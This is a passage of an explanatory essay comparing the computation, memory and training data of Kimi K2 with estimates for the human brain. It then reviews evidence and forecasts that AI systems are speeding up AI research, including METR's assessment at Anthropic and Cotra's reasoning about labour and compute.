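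A shortage of memory can therefore raise the price of AI and limit the number of users without preventing anyone from building it. Speed is harder to increase by adding hardware. Cannell notes that 1,000 processors with enough memory for one brain-sized model can run 1,000 copies of it at human speed, but can't run one copy 1,000 times faster. Latency may also set a real limit on training runs, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at about 10^31 FLOP, thousands of times the largest runs of 2026.

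### Recent models beside the brain

The table roughly compares the same model with each of the brain estimates. The training compute figure uses the standard six FLOP per active parameter per token and the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. The figure for a person's lifetime reading comes from Cotra's estimate that GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would take about 100 lifetimes to read.

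| Quantity | Kimi K2 | Brain or person |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 3 × 10^12, at 50 tokens per second | 10^13 to 10^17 (Carlsmith); 10^14 or less (Byrnes) |
| Storage | 1 terabyte | 59 terabytes (Bartol and colleagues); 0.01 to 0.1 (Byrnes) |
| Data used per second | 1.6 × 10^12 parameters | 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses (AI Impacts) |
| Training or learning | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (Cotra) |
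| Text | 1.55 × 10^13 tokens | 3 × 10^9 tokens in a lifetime |

Kimi K2 uses less computation than any of these estimates for the brain, even though it writes much faster than a person. Carlsmith's median estimate implies that an hour of human thought takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Kimi K2 could produce about 56 million tokens, or several hundred books, with that much computation.

Training used about three times as much computation as Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime, but about 5,000 times as much text as a person reads. The brain therefore does more than a thousand times as much computation per token read as the model did in training. Much of the brain's computation goes into seeing, hearing and moving, so this ratio overstates how much it uses for reading. Even so, the ratio fits Cannell's view that brains use computation to make up for scarce experience, while language models use more data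 to make up for scarce computation.

The leading models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than Kimi K2, and their developers don't publish their sizes. If one of them had ten times as many parameters as Kimi K2, both in total and used per token, it would still need about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory. Both figures are below Moravec's estimates for the brain. Developers can let a model reason for hours or run many copies on one problem, so the total computation for a hard task may be much greater.

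These models outperform most specialists on many well-specified problems in mathematics and programming, but people still dispute whether the models can learn a job as an employee does. A new employee's brain changes every day, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can still use whatever is in its current text, including notes from earlier work that developers give it.

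The evidence favours the lower estimates of the computation needed to run a system. If 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s is enough for expert work in mathematics and programming, such work requires far less than the 10^20 or more that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to the brain. Byrnes was right that a machine could do a great deal with modest computing power, though he expected this to come from a different algorithm. The abilities still in dispute might need more computation, particularly if a system must keep training while it works.

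McCarthy's position is the least accurate, at least for the methods researchers have found. A 1970s computer performing a million operations per second would take about 18 hours to produce one token from Kimi K2, even if it could hold the model in memory. A far more compact program might exist, but researchers haven't found one for general intelligence in fifty years of work.

Moravec did better, since AI advanced rapidly in the decade when he expected the hardware. An RTX 4090 has about the speed he specified for his $1,000 machine, but it would take 42 of them to hold Kimi K2 in memory. The advances came instead from training in data centres that cost far more, and many users share the resulting models. He had foreseen part of this in 1998, when he suggested that large computers at the factory would do the training and pass the results to cheaper robots.

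The results for training compute favour the lower anchors in Cotra's range. Models reached expert level in some fields with far less training compute than her medium- and long-horizon anchors, even after adjustment for better algorithms. It is still unclear whether they can reach that level in every field without training on much longer tasks.

### AI systems as researchers

Compute and ideas are becoming less separate, because AI systems now do part of the research. Forecasters who argue over which of the two is the limit have assumed that factories supply computers and people supply ideas. If more computation can produce more research, it can also reduce the time needed to find better algorithms.

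The strongest evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration.

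METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research but considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants and did not yet hand whole projects to them. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic removed it from the report.

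Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
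2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra suggests that the current figure might be about 10.

The growth rates that Astral Codex Ten cites from Epoch AI lead to a similar result for the first step. Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 10.8-fold. Doubling that pace means squaring the annual growth factor, to 117-fold. If training compute still grows only 3.6-fold a year, algorithms must improve about 32-fold. That is about 3.2 times their current pace, because about 3.2 successive threefold gains make a 32-fold gain.

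The second step is more doubtful. For a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms, labour must rise about sixfold if it matters as much as experiment compute, about 16-fold if it has only a third of the weight, and about fourfold if it has two thirds. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure, but Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers.

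Another estimate uses the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its projects in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if a line of code was as useful as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Kwa's estimate is lower than Cotra's, but it is a minimum, covers only coding and describes an earlier period.

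Once labour is plentiful, computing power for experiments may become the limit again. Suppose a research team spends half its time writing and thinking and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI made the writing and thinking instantaneous, the team would work only twice as fast. Cotra's square-root rule is more optimistic. It has no such ceiling, so a hundredfold increase in labour always makes progress ten times as fast. The difference matters mainly for large speed-ups.

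METR, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would block progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these limits had changed several times during the study. In a July note, two METR researchers (2026) had also found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck. They thought the most uncertain relationship was how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of algorithms.

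Current forecasts of AI timelines therefore treat labour and compute as joint inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models the process with a few equations. The date it predicts depends mostly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly AI takes over research tasks. METR published it in February, before the measurements at Anthropic.

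The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model that divides research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In December 2025 its median date for the full automation of coding was around 2032, three to five years later than in its previous model. Much of the change came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. A doubling of the pace by October 2026 is evidence that the change went too far.

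In that model, better coding helps less and less as experiments become the bottleneck. Better research taste continues to help, because a researcher who chooses experiments well learns more from each one. Most of the simulated progress towards human-level AI comes from software. The simulations vary widely after AI takes over the research. In some, AI reaches superintelligence within months, and in others the acceleration fades until more computing power arrives.
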